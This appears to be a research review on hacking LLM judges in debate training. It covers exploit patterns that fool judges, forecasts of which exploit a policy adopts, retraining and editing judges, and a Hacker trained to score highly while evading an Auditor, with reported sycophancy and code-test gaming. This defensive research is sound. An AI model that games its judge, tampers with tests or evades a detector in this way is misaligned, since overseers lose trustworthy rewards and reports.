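The code around a judge is ordinary software, so fuzzing suits it well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which a model repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to human ratings. The model replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the surrounding code silently filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the broken instructions.

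Unreadable verdicts are harder to handle in debate. With a lone proposer, a developer can safely count them as rejections. In debate, that rule would reward the critic for writing text that makes the judge's output unreadable, and counting them as acceptances would reward the proposer for doing the same. It would probably be better to query the judge again, and to test before training how easily either debater can cause the problem.

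### Letting the debater search

Best-of-N sampling, unlike the methods above, uses the model that is going to be trained. Arcadia Alignment used a form of it on a proposer and critic together. In the basic version, the developer samples N responses to a question from the model and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. A larger N stands in for stronger training. On questions with known answers, the developer can plot the accuracy of the selected responses against N. If the judge's score keeps rising while accuracy starts to fall, the model can already produce responses that exploit flaws in the judge. Reading the selected wrong answers may show what those flaws are.

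*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes best-of-N sampling as a Monte Carlo search for high-scoring outputs and notes that a larger N makes it easier to find responses that exploit the scorer's errors. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier work commonly found that performance rose with N at first and then fell. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same rise and fall with reward models trained to imitate a more trusted one. The effect was more pronounced when their training labels were noisy or few.

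In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), each debater generated several arguments, and a preference model prompted much like the judge picked the most persuasive. The debaters' skill ratings and the judge's accuracy both rose the most when the preference model and the judge were the same model. Selecting arguments for their effect on a particular judge can evidently make its verdicts more accurate, at least when both sides do it and have evidence that the judge can't see. A developer running this test should therefore measure the judge's accuracy and not treat every gain in persuasiveness as a sign of hacking.

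Best-of-N sampling often misses rare exploits. If a model produces a pattern with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 50 samples, the chance is 64% for a pattern that appears in 2% of responses, but about 0.5% for one that appears once in 10,000. A training run with 256 responses per step would produce the rarer pattern seven or eight times on average in 300 steps, and any reward it earned would make it more common.

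### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

The result of best-of-N sampling depends on both how often the policy produces a pattern and how often the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues measured these rates separately before training, then trained policies to see which exploit would appear first.

One study tested 14 families of worthless answers. Some were just a "{", random characters, or an opener such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. Others claimed that the answer was correct, in French, in look-alike letters, as a fake system notice, or by appealing to the writer's "advanced algorithms". The researchers gave seven judges a fixed example from each family as the answer to each of 471 mathematics problems and counted how often each judge marked it correct. The results varied widely between judges. xVerify accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B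 accepted "{" on 84.7% of them and almost none of the other patterns.

Multiplying exposure, the product of these two rates, by N, the number of responses per training step, expresses it as rewarded exploits per step:

$$E = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here p is the policy's propensity to produce the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose a policy produces 256 responses a step. A pattern that makes up 2% of them and passes 61% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times a step. A pattern that makes up 0.5% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times. The policy is therefore rewarded more often for the first pattern, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

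The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that almost never produces such answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 families, so exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted all of them. The team therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three starting policies. The researchers could then test whether propensity matters by changing a pattern's propensity while keeping the judge the same.

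They then ran GRPO for 300 steps in 36 main runs, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. They counted a pattern as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of its false-positive rate and its propensity. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

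No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in these runs. For the patterns that did take off, exploitation began at a step roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure. By that rule, the pattern in the example above, which earned 3.1 rewards a step, would take off at around step 90.

The audit also explains why policies more often exploited the more accurate of two related judges. That judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the less accurate one accepted them on 13% and 37%.

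Testing only the judge is still worthwhile. Lyu and colleagues scored how well each measure separated exploited from unexploited patterns, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exposure scored 0.974, and the false-positive rate alone scored 0.937. A list of what the judge accepts is therefore a good guide to which flaws are dangerous, but a much less reliable guide to which one will cause trouble first.

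### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues classed problems as hard if the original policy solved them in one or two of eight attempts, and as easy if it solved them in five to seven. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, seven had exploitation on the hard set and none had it on the easy set.

The cause lies in how GRPO compares each response with its group. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group of eight, an accepted response receives the advantage

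$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. The formula gives 1.87 at 20% and 0.70 at 64%, so each successful exploit on a hard problem pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly as one on an easy problem. These values are slightly smaller than those in the earlier GRPO example because Lyu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation.

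Rejected attempts also matter because they push the policy away from a pattern. On average, training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in the group. If the judge accepts the pattern at rate FPR and the other responses at rate q, the average push on the pattern is (FPR − q)/√(q(1 − q)), in units of the group's standard deviation. A pattern that passes 61% of the time gets +1.03 on hard problems, where q is 0.20. On easy problems, where q is 0.64, it gets −0.06, and training slowly removes it because the policy earns more reward by solving the problems.

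The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, and the researchers did not train on sets drawn from a single source, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. But the arithmetic still gives developers a reason to test the judge on problems that the proposer usually gets wrong, and perhaps to start training on problems that the proposer can often solve.

### Blocking one exploit and waiting for the next

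Blocking the pattern that an audit identifies as most dangerous may not stop a policy from exploiting the judge. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern masked, so that a rule rejected it in both training and evaluation. In two of these runs, they masked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the policy had originally exploited a different pattern, and it exploited that one again.

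In the other two runs, they masked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, after which the policy exploited a different pattern. In one run, this was the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. In the other, the predicted pattern passed 30% of the time when the judge was accepting 26% of all responses, so using it gained the policy almost nothing. The policy instead exploited a pattern with slightly lower exposure but a higher pass rate.

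Four runs are limited evidence that fixing a single flaw achieves little if several others have similar exposure. A developer who fixes flaws in order of how easily they fool the judge may start with one that the policy wasn't going to use. The mask completely repaired one family and had no effect on the rest. Retraining a judge on examples might repair that family less thoroughly but also protect the judge against related patterns.

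Even a correct forecast covers only the start of training. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure disagreed with either the false-positive rate or the propensity. The pattern with higher exposure came first every time:

| Judge | Higher-exposure pattern: exposure (pass rate) | Other pattern: exposure (pass rate) | First takes off at step | Other takes off at step |
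|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority: 3.33 (61%) | Empty explanation: 1.35 (90%) | 60 | never |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority: 3.37 (61%) | Empty explanation: 0.89 (90%) | 50 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{": 4.33 (69%) | "Thought process:": 1.46 (86%) | 40 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{": 4.55 (69%) | "Thought process:": 1.24 (86%) | 40 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty explanation: 3.23 (90%) | Fake system notice: 1.43 (30%) | 60 | never |
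| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty explanation: 3.66 (90%) | Fake system notice: 1.55 (30%) | 50 | never |

In three runs the other pattern, the empty explanation, later spread too, and by step 300 it had replaced the first. Its exposure before training had been below 1.5, which would have looked harmless in an audit. It spread, again, because responses are compared within each group. At first the judge accepts few responses, so almost any exploit scores above the group's average, and the one that collects rewards fastest spreads. Once a pattern that passes 61% of the time fills most of the group, the average acceptance rate approaches 61%. After that, only a pattern that passes more often can gain, such as the empty explanation, which passes 90% of the time. In the run where this did not happen, the policy had stopped producing empty explanations, so training could not reinforce them.

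A developer therefore needs both lists, the one by exposure to see what is likely to go wrong first and the one by false-positive rate to see what may follow if the policy keeps producing it.

### How far the forecast can be trusted

All of this evidence comes from one small policy trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judges also had the reference answer, unlike most judges in debate training. In the main runs, planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary data would likely contain. In the six two-pattern runs, which are more realistic, exploitation came somewhat earlier than the timing rule predicted.

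The forecast covers only exploit families that someone has already thought of, and the team's detectors ignored any response that contained real mathematical work. They would therefore count a full solution followed by invented approval from the critic as an ordinary attempt. Kenton and colleagues' lone proposer learned to produce roughly this kind of response without anyone planting the behavior.

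Measuring propensity is also difficult when a pattern is rare. *Reward hacking indicators*, a report from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tested a faster way to estimate rare exploit rates on coding problems. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to exploit the tests, collected the opening words of its reasoning, and made the original model continue from them. They then weighted the results to correct for how unlikely the original model was to begin that way by itself, a method called importance sampling. At the first checkpoint, this gave an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, far below the rate of about 3 in 10,000 from ordinary sampling.

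The estimates were wrong because most early exploits seemed accidental. In 62.5% of the 56 exploits sampled at one early checkpoint, the model's reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", so prompting it with scheming thoughts missed the way most exploits arose. The trend in the estimates was more useful, and after two or three checkpoints it perfectly separated the six cases in which exploits later became common from the ten in which they did not. But the comparison was mostly between a model trained on exploits and models that were not, and the experiments used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so predicting exploits in real training would be harder.

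Propensities also differ between model families. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, gpt-oss models learned from examples to exploit new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models, which improved significantly only when explicitly asked to hack. A developer who replaces the debaters' base model would need to repeat the propensity measurements even if the judge stays the same.

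Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that hacking in practice is often subtle and involves several of the judge's biases at once. An audit that scores each pattern separately could therefore underrate a combination, such as a long answer that cites an authority and ends with a favourable verdict.

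### What changes when there is a critic

Nobody has yet tested exposure as a forecast in debate training, so what follows is inference from the experiments above.

When a critic can reply, the judge no longer has one false-positive rate for each pattern, because its verdict also depends on what the critic says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured this effect on programming and logic puzzles, using untrained debaters and a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. In three of five pairings of debaters and judge, adding a critic lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejects stayed about the same. The other two pairings showed no benefit. In those, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution much less often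 once the critic had spoken.

An audit for debate should therefore show the judge each pattern together with replies from the actual critic. A lone "{" might pass 85% of the time by itself but almost never after a critic points out that it isn't an answer, while an elaborate false proof might pass as often with the critic's reply as without it. These pass rates would also change during training, because the critic might learn to expose a pattern or drop a useful objection for one that wins more often.

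The critic needs an audit of its own, since it earns reward from false rejects. Its exposure for a given trick would be

$$E_{\text{critic}} = N \times s \times c \times \text{FRR}$$

where s is the share of the proposer's answers that are right, c is how often the critic uses the trick on them, and FRR is how often the judge then wrongly rejects the answer. Suppose there are 256 debates a step, 75% of the answers are right, the critic invents a quotation in 2% of its replies, and this leads to a false reject 30% of the time. The trick then earns about 1.2 unfair wins a step. If the proposer improves until 90% of its answers are right, the figure rises to about 1.4 without any change in the judge or the critic. As before, the trick spreads only if it wins more often than the critic's other replies.

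Counting wins may also miss some weaknesses when a debater's reward is the share of several verdicts in its favor, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. A trick such as quibbling can then raise the reward without changing the majority, and training can reinforce these small shifts long before they overturn a decision. A test for such a judge should therefore measure how far a trick moves the average verdict.

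Lyu and colleagues' threshold of 1.92 rewards per step should not be expected to hold under these conditions, because it came from particular training settings and from policies with no opponent. Auditors will probably still need to measure both what the debaters produce and what the judge accepts, and to repeat these measurements as training changes both debaters. The computing time need not prevent this. Auditing the judges took about 12 hours on one modest graphics card, while the main experiment took about 175 hours on a larger one. An audit with live critics would take longer, since each test would require a full debate.

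## How is a judge retrained on the attacks collected against it?

After an audit or a training run, a developer has transcripts in which the judge gave the wrong verdict. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, masking one pattern achieved little because the policies soon exploited another. Retraining the judge on many labelled attacks might also protect it against similar ones. The experiments in this section repaired models that score or compare single responses, and none included a critic. They give a fair idea of how far a repair can reduce known weaknesses, but no direct evidence of how a critic would respond to the repaired judge.

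### One repair cycle, step by step

The developer starts by collecting suspicious wins. On problems with known answers, these are simply the judge's wrong verdicts. Elsewhere, the developer needs some other sign of trouble. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, suggest one for reward models. For each prompt they have two responses that people have ranked, and they give an attacker's response a suspicion score:

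$$S = (1 - C) \times G$$

G is the margin by which the attacker's response outscores the preferred response, divided by the margin by which the preferred response outscores the rejected one. C compares directions in the reward model's internal activations. It is close to 1 if the attacker's response differs from the rejected response in the same way as the preferred response does. Suppose the reward model gives the rejected response 1 point, the preferred one 3 and the attacker's 5. Then G = (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, and if C is 0.2, S is 0.8. The attacker's response has received a very high score for unusual reasons, so it goes into the collection. S can't be calculated without ranked pairs, so it isn't available for questions that nobody can answer.

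*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and sorts failures by whether the policy, the reward model or both failed. If the policy writes a harmful answer and the reward model gives it a low score, further training should correct the policy. Sometimes the reward model prefers a harmful answer that the policy wouldn't write. In the worst case, the policy writes a harmful answer and the reward model prefers it. *ARES* adds both kinds of reward-model failure to its repair set. In a debate, the worst case corresponds to an exploit with high exposure.

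The next step is to remove duplicates. A trick as common as the lone proposer's invented comments would crowd everything else out of a raw sample of late transcripts. The developer can group similar transcripts and keep a limited number from each.

Each remaining transcript must be labeled with the correct verdict on the proposer's answer, not on the trick used in the debate. If a critic invents a quotation while attacking a wrong solution, the label is still "reject" because the solution is wrong.

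Labels need checking even when the developer writes the attacks. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, asked GPT-4o to write flawed responses that displayed a chosen bias, such as attractive formatting, and then to confirm that each was worse than the original good response. This check removed 11.9% of them. In one case, a user had said "I want to argue with you", and the supposedly bad response, a well-organised guide to debating, was better than the original, so a judge trained on that pair would have learned to reject the better answer.

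The developer then mixes the attacks with ordinary transcripts and fine-tunes the judge. For a scalar (single-score) reward model, the usual training data are pairs of responses, and the loss falls as the better response's score rises above the worse one's. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, add a penalty for each response y that they have tampered with to make y′:

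$$w \times \max\big(0,\; s(y') - s(y)\big)^2$$

Here, s is the score and w is the penalty weight. If inserting an irrelevant sentence raises a response's score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the insertion lowers the score, there is no penalty.

A judge that writes out its reasoning can be trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for each correct verdict. Zhou and colleagues did this with GRPO, after training the judge to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on a small set of examples. They measured what share of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong when they added a bias. For a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 26.9% at the start and 26.4% after imitation alone. Reinforcement learning alone lowered it to 12.7%, and the two stages together lowered it to 10.8%. Training a judge only to imitate example answers may therefore do little to protect it from bias.

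The last step is to test the retrained judge on at least three sets of transcripts: unseen examples of the old attacks, attacks of a kind the retraining didn't cover, and clean transcripts, which should include honest ones that look like attacks.

### Honest transcripts that look like attacks

Suppose a proposer writes 10,000 solutions, of which 7,500 are right. 300 of the right solutions include a true claim that the answer was checked, and 500 of the wrong ones include the same claim when it is false. The judge accepts all 800. The developer then retrains the judge on the 500 false accepts, with no examples in which the claim is true. The simplest rule that fits this data is to reject every solution that claims a check. A judge that learns this rule correctly rejects the 500 wrong solutions but also rejects the 300 right ones.

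The judge is now more accurate overall, but the critic has a new way to attack it. If the critic can persuade the judge that a solution makes such a claim, perhaps by inventing a quotation, the other 7,200 correct solutions are also at risk.

To prevent this, the repair set should also contain correct solutions that make the claim. If 75% of all solutions are correct, the 500 attacks need to be balanced by about 1,500 correct solutions that make the claim, so that the claim does not help predict the verdict. Only 300 occurred naturally, so the developer would have to add a truthful claim to other correct solutions. Emphatic critiques need the same balancing, because some of them are right. Tricks with hardly any honest use, such as impersonating the judge, need less.

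Liang and colleagues tested what happens without such examples. Their repair data included FalseReject, a dataset meant to prevent needless refusals. When they left it out, the final policy wrongly refused 19% of harmless requests instead of 10%, while the policy's safety rate on StrongReject, a set of attack prompts, rose from 97% to 99%. A developer who tested only on attacks would have picked the worse data mixture. Even with FalseReject included, the repaired reward model improved from 95.5% to 100% on requests that a model should refuse but fell from 95.2% to 93.4% on similar-looking requests that it should answer.

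Zhou and colleagues' repaired Qwen-based scalar judge may also over-correct. Its accuracy was 75.5% on ordinary pairs and 80.5% on the same pairs with added biases, whereas adding biases lowered the accuracy of all 18 existing judges they tested. For seven of the nine biases in this test, the worse response carries the added feature, so a judge that marks down flattery or confident wording, instead of ignoring it, would do especially well. Filtering may explain part of the gap, since the team discarded rewritten pairs when a stronger model disagreed with the original human preference. Putting the flattery in the better response would test for over-correction directly, but the benchmark puts it in the worse one.

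Adding more attack data can make a judge worse. Zhou and colleagues got their best result for the reasoning judge with one biased pair for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, the share of flipped verdicts was slightly higher, at 11.9%, and agreement with the correct preferences on RMB, a general test of judges, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

### What a single repair achieves

Training the judge at all accounts for some of the improvement in these studies, so the fair comparison is with a judge that had the same training without the attacks. For Zhou and colleagues' reasoning judge, ordinary training reduced flipped verdicts from 26.9% to 20.7%, and training with biased examples reduced them to 10.8%. For the scalar judge, the rate was 33.3% with ordinary training and 12.2% with both biased examples and a changed loss function. Adding the biased examples alone lowered it to 14.4%,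 so most of the reduction came from the data. The main drawback was lower agreement on JudgeBench, the benchmark of objectively correct answers, where it fell from 53.4% to 49.7% for the reasoning judge and from 60.9% to 58.3% for the scalar judge.

The test used the same twelve biases as the training data, but its prompts came from another dataset and a different model did most of the rewriting, so it measured resistance to new examples of familiar attacks. For comparison, the team trained judges on OffsetBias, an older dataset of attractive but wrong responses that doesn't target these biases one by one. The scalar judge trained on OffsetBias still changed 29.6% of its correct verdicts. Training on one set of attractive wrong answers evidently gave limited protection against another.

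Tamber and colleagues tested this kind of transfer more directly. They trained a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B against three kinds of tampering: crude edits such as misspelled or shuffled words, word swaps chosen using the model's gradients, and inserted sentences. They also trained it on small disturbances to its internal representation of the text. They then ran a new automated search against each model, which edited bad responses until they outscored good ones, trying up to 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps.

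Retraining cut the success rate of crude edits from 93.3% to 62.7% and that of gradient-guided swaps from 95.3% to 64.7%. Inserting an irrelevant sentence into a good response had raised its score 2.33% of the time, which fell to 0.03%. But the training left out one attack, which replaces words with natural-sounding alternatives suggested by another language model. Its success rate fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%.

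The repair raised the average number of steps this attack needed from 49 to 83 but did not stop it. A test limited to 60 steps could therefore have made the model look much safer than it was. Tamber and colleagues warn about this problem. Their attacks also edit text word by word, and there is no particular reason to expect that from a debater trained by reinforcement learning.

They then trained policies against the repaired reward models, which is closer to what a debater does. Gemini 3 Flash compared these policies' responses with those of policies trained against an unrepaired reward model. In one setting, it preferred the policy from the repaired model in 46.3% of comparisons and the other in 42.6%, and the rest were ties. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The gain is small and depends on another language model's judgments.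 A more heavily repaired reward model had a higher loss on ordinary validation data than the unrepaired one, but the policies trained against it were about as good as those from the moderately repaired model, so accuracy on ordinary data was again a poor guide to how well a reward model trains policies.

Liang and colleagues repaired the reward model, then used it to retrain the policy. A model they call the Safety Mentor writes harmful requests by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and it reuses combinations that have worked. Collecting 4,000 failures took nine hours on eight graphics cards. Retraining the reward model took another two and a half hours, and retraining the policy took one and a half. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 75% to 95%.

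The order seems to matter. When the team retrained the policy on 3,000 attacks but kept the original reward model, the policy scored only 86% on HarmBench. Repairing both models with 2,000 attacks gave 91%, so having more attacks doesn't explain the difference. For debate, this suggests that repairing the judge has limited use unless the debaters then train against the repaired version.

A second search by the Safety Mentor found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. The drop is large, but the search used the same kinds of components as before, and the count covers failures of either model. The team says the method isn't designed to stop some known attacks, such as optimised nonsense strings added to a request.

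### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A search built from a list of topics and tactics can miss attacks that a trained policy would find. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore trained a policy to write poor responses that a reward model scores highly, then retrained the reward model on those responses. Their method, Adv-RM, identifies attacks by looking for responses on which reward models disagree. Beigi and colleagues object that reward models trained on similar data share blind spots, so a response that fools both models produces no disagreement.

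Their own method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, leaves the reward model as it is and adds a detector, the Auditor. It reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. An attacker called the Hacker trains at the same time, mainly to maximise

$$R + 0.5 \ln A$$

where R is the reward model's score. If the Auditor is 90% sure that the response is genuine, the second term costs the Hacker only 0.05 points. At 10%, it costs 1.15. The Hacker therefore looks for responses that score well and also escape detection, while the Auditor keeps learning from those it missed.

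After both have trained, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward R × A^γ, where R is the original reward and A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that a response is genuine. The exponent γ, usually 2, sets how sharply the reward drops as A falls. The Auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits, so with γ = 2 a typical genuine response keeps 79% of its reward and a typical exploit keeps about 4%.

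The comparison below covers policies built on Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means hard-coding a program's outputs or tampering with its tests.

| Reward used to train the policy | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| Reward model repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
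| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's attacks | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's attacks reduced both kinds of exploit but lowered helpfulness by almost nine points. The drop could have occurred because the retrained model also started to mark down good responses, though the experiment doesn't establish this. The Auditor avoided nearly all of the drop.

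The Auditor's advantage over the retrained reward model may come from having its own parameters and using information in the activations that the final score omits. Among high-scoring responses, the reward model gave genuine answers an average score of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, but its activations differed enough for the Auditor to tell most of them apart. Beigi and colleagues instead argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix, whereas the Auditor checks responses throughout training. This isn't convincing, because the Auditor is frozen during this stage and the retrained reward model also scores every response.

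The experiments also tested the Auditor on exploits it had not been trained on. After training on sycophancy alone, it cut the average length of padded responses from 347 to 178 tokens, close to the 162 reached by an Auditor trained on length. It reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. So a detector trained on one exploit may also catch related ones, but a developer can't count on it to catch unrelated ones.

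In debate, a detector would create a problem that doesn't arise when training a single policy. If the critic receives whatever reward the proposer loses, every false alarm about an honest solution rewards the critic, so the critic could learn to write text that triggers the detector. Two changes, both untested, would probably make this safer. The detector could examine each debater's text separately, and a debater's reward could be withheld without giving it to the other side.

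### Editing a reward model without retraining it

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, repair a scalar reward model by changing only its last layer. This layer turns the model's internal representation of a response, a list of numbers h, into a score by multiplying it with a list of weights w. The team takes pairs in which the reward model preferred a manipulated response to a good one and averages the difference between their representations. This gives a direction v for each type of manipulation. The edit is

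$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where P picks out the part of w that lies along these directions and α sets the strength of the edit.

For example, suppose w is (3, 4) and the manipulation lies entirely along the first coordinate. A manipulated response with h = (2, 0.5) scores 3 × 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 8, and a good response with h = (0.5, 1) scores 5.5. With α = 1, w becomes (0, 4), so the manipulated response scores 2 and the good one scores 4.

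The team tested the edit on eight reward models, using a benchmark of manipulated answers to legal and general questions. For each model, the edit targeted the three or four professional-domain manipulations that had fooled that model most. According to the paper's results table, the models preferred the good response to the one manipulated in these ways in 62.3% of cases on average before the repair, 69.6% after the better of two fine-tuning recipes, and 86.2% after the edit. (The paper's text reports a slightly smaller gain.) The fine-tuning used only a fifth of the professional-domain examples and hardly changed some of the models, so more thorough retraining might have done better.

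The edit can also over-correct. Because v lies within the part that P picks out, the new weight along v is (1 − α) times the old one. At α = 1, the feature no longer affects the reward. Above 1, the reward model penalises the feature, even in honest responses. The team chose α separately for each of the eight models, with values from 1.10 to 2.50. On manipulations that the edit didn't target, five models improved and three got slightly worse, although the team wrote in the text that all eight improved. One model's accuracy on a harder test rose from 32% to 64% for chat but fell from 36% to 29% for mathematics.

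The edit's main advantage is speed, since a developer could apply it soon after discovering an exploit. But it requires a model with a single scoring layer. A debate judge that reasons before giving a verdict may make its mistake in the reasoning, and changing the last step wouldn't fix that.

### How demanding the tests were

The repairs are hard to rank because the researchers tested them in such different ways.

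| Repair | Were the test attacks new in kind? | Did a fresh attacker face the repaired model? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-aware training (Zhou and colleagues) | No, new examples of the same twelve biases | No |
| Training on tampered text (Tamber and colleagues) | One of the four was | Yes, a new search and newly trained policies |
| Repair of reward model and policy (Liang and colleagues) | Partly, through separate benchmarks | The same search ran again, and a policy trained on the repaired model |
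| Adv-RM, as Beigi and colleagues ran it | Yes, it had no training on their three exploits | Yes, a newly trained policy |
| Detector (Beigi and colleagues) | Mostly not, apart from the transfer tests | Yes, a newly trained policy, but no new Hacker |
| Editing the last layer (Liu and colleagues) | Partly, through manipulations outside the edit | No |

A newly trained policy is a more relevant test than a fixed set of attacks, but it can still be a weak attacker. When Beigi and colleagues trained their Hacker on the final policy's reward, R × A^γ, only 44% of its output was verified exploits, compared with 71% under its usual objective. The share fell because honest good answers also earn a high reward. The final policy therefore tested the Auditor less severely than a new Hacker would have. Debaters in training have similarly mixed incentives, so an ordinary training run shows what is likely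 to happen under the same conditions, but it is weaker evidence of what a stronger or longer-trained debater could find.

For a debate judge, the fresh attackers would have to include both a proposer and a critic, because a repair that stops the proposer from winning with invented approval might also make it easier for the critic to get correct answers rejected. A developer can check for this by training each of them from the original starting model against the repaired judge, on problems with known answers, and counting false accepts and false rejects separately. Also pairing each new debater with an older opponent would help show whether one kind of error fell because the judge changed or because the other side argued differently.

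## How can the judge be updated while the debaters are still training?

A repaired judge has learned only from the attacks the developer has already collected, and debaters who train against it may find others. The developer could keep collecting attacks and updating the judge during training. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues proposed this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), after an experiment in which people debated reading-comprehension questions before human judges. In their plan, an AI judge first learns from people's verdicts on many debates. AI debaters then train against it while people keep supplying verdicts on new subjects and on the debaters' latest arguments. They hoped this would limit reward hacking and keep the judge reliable on unfamiliar material.

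The team foresaw that human judges, who must not know the answer in advance, would learn more about a subject the longer they judged debates on it. The AI judge might also learn to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the debate, and then its verdicts would no longer reward good arguments. Training it on human verdicts instead of correct answers might help, but the team wasn't sure it would be enough.

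### Two debate experiments that updated the judge

At least two experiments have trained the judge and the debaters together. A 2023 Anthropic progress update by Radhakrishnan describes one. Two copies of a debater based on Claude 2 read a story, and each wrote one statement in favour of its assigned answer without seeing the other's. The judge, also based on Claude 2, saw only the statements, in which a program had marked whether each quotation came from the story. Each debater's reward was the judge's raw score for its answer minus the raw score for the other debater's answer. In a random share of the debates, the judge also trained on the correct answer, which was not used to calculate the debaters' rewards.

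On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% at the start to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A control judge that trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the gain came from better use of the arguments rather than memorised answers. Meanwhile, the debaters became more persuasive, and later versions generally beat earlier ones.

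This result is encouraging, but it only shows that accuracy improved, and accuracy is a poor guide to how easily a judge can be exploited. Anthropic was still planning a harder test, in which the debaters would keep training on a new kind of question while the judge stayed frozen. The debaters also never answered each other, so the experiment included nothing like a critic attacking a finished solution.

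In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained debaters and a judge to decide whether Python programs met their specifications. For each pair of programs, they inserted a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o models debated, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged. All of them learned by expert iteration, in which a model learns to imitate its own successful attempts. In each of eight rounds, the team fine-tuned the original models again on the attempts from all previous rounds.

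Debate gave a modest improvement over a judge trained alone. The largest gains, of around 11%, came when the judge could question one or two provers that weren't opposing each other. In debate, the judge accepted too few correct programs, and the updates made this worse because the training data included only attempts in which its verdict was right. Suppose a judge sees 100 correct and 100 faulty programs, accepts 20 of the correct ones and rejects 95 of the faulty ones. Of its 115 right verdicts, 95 (83%) are rejections, so training on them makes it reject even more.

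Hammond and Adam-Day countered this drift towards rejection by replacing the judge's verdict with the true one in a share of the attempts, and they reduced that share over time. The acceptance rate became much more stable. Average accuracy rose under some protocols and fell under others, but the number of programs that the judge got wrong in all ten attempts fell under every protocol, and debate did particularly well on this measure. The same drift would be more harmful in debate training with a critic, because the critic benefits from false rejects.

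Both experiments tested the judge with debaters that had trained alongside it. The closest evidence on newly trained attackers comes from a simpler game.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

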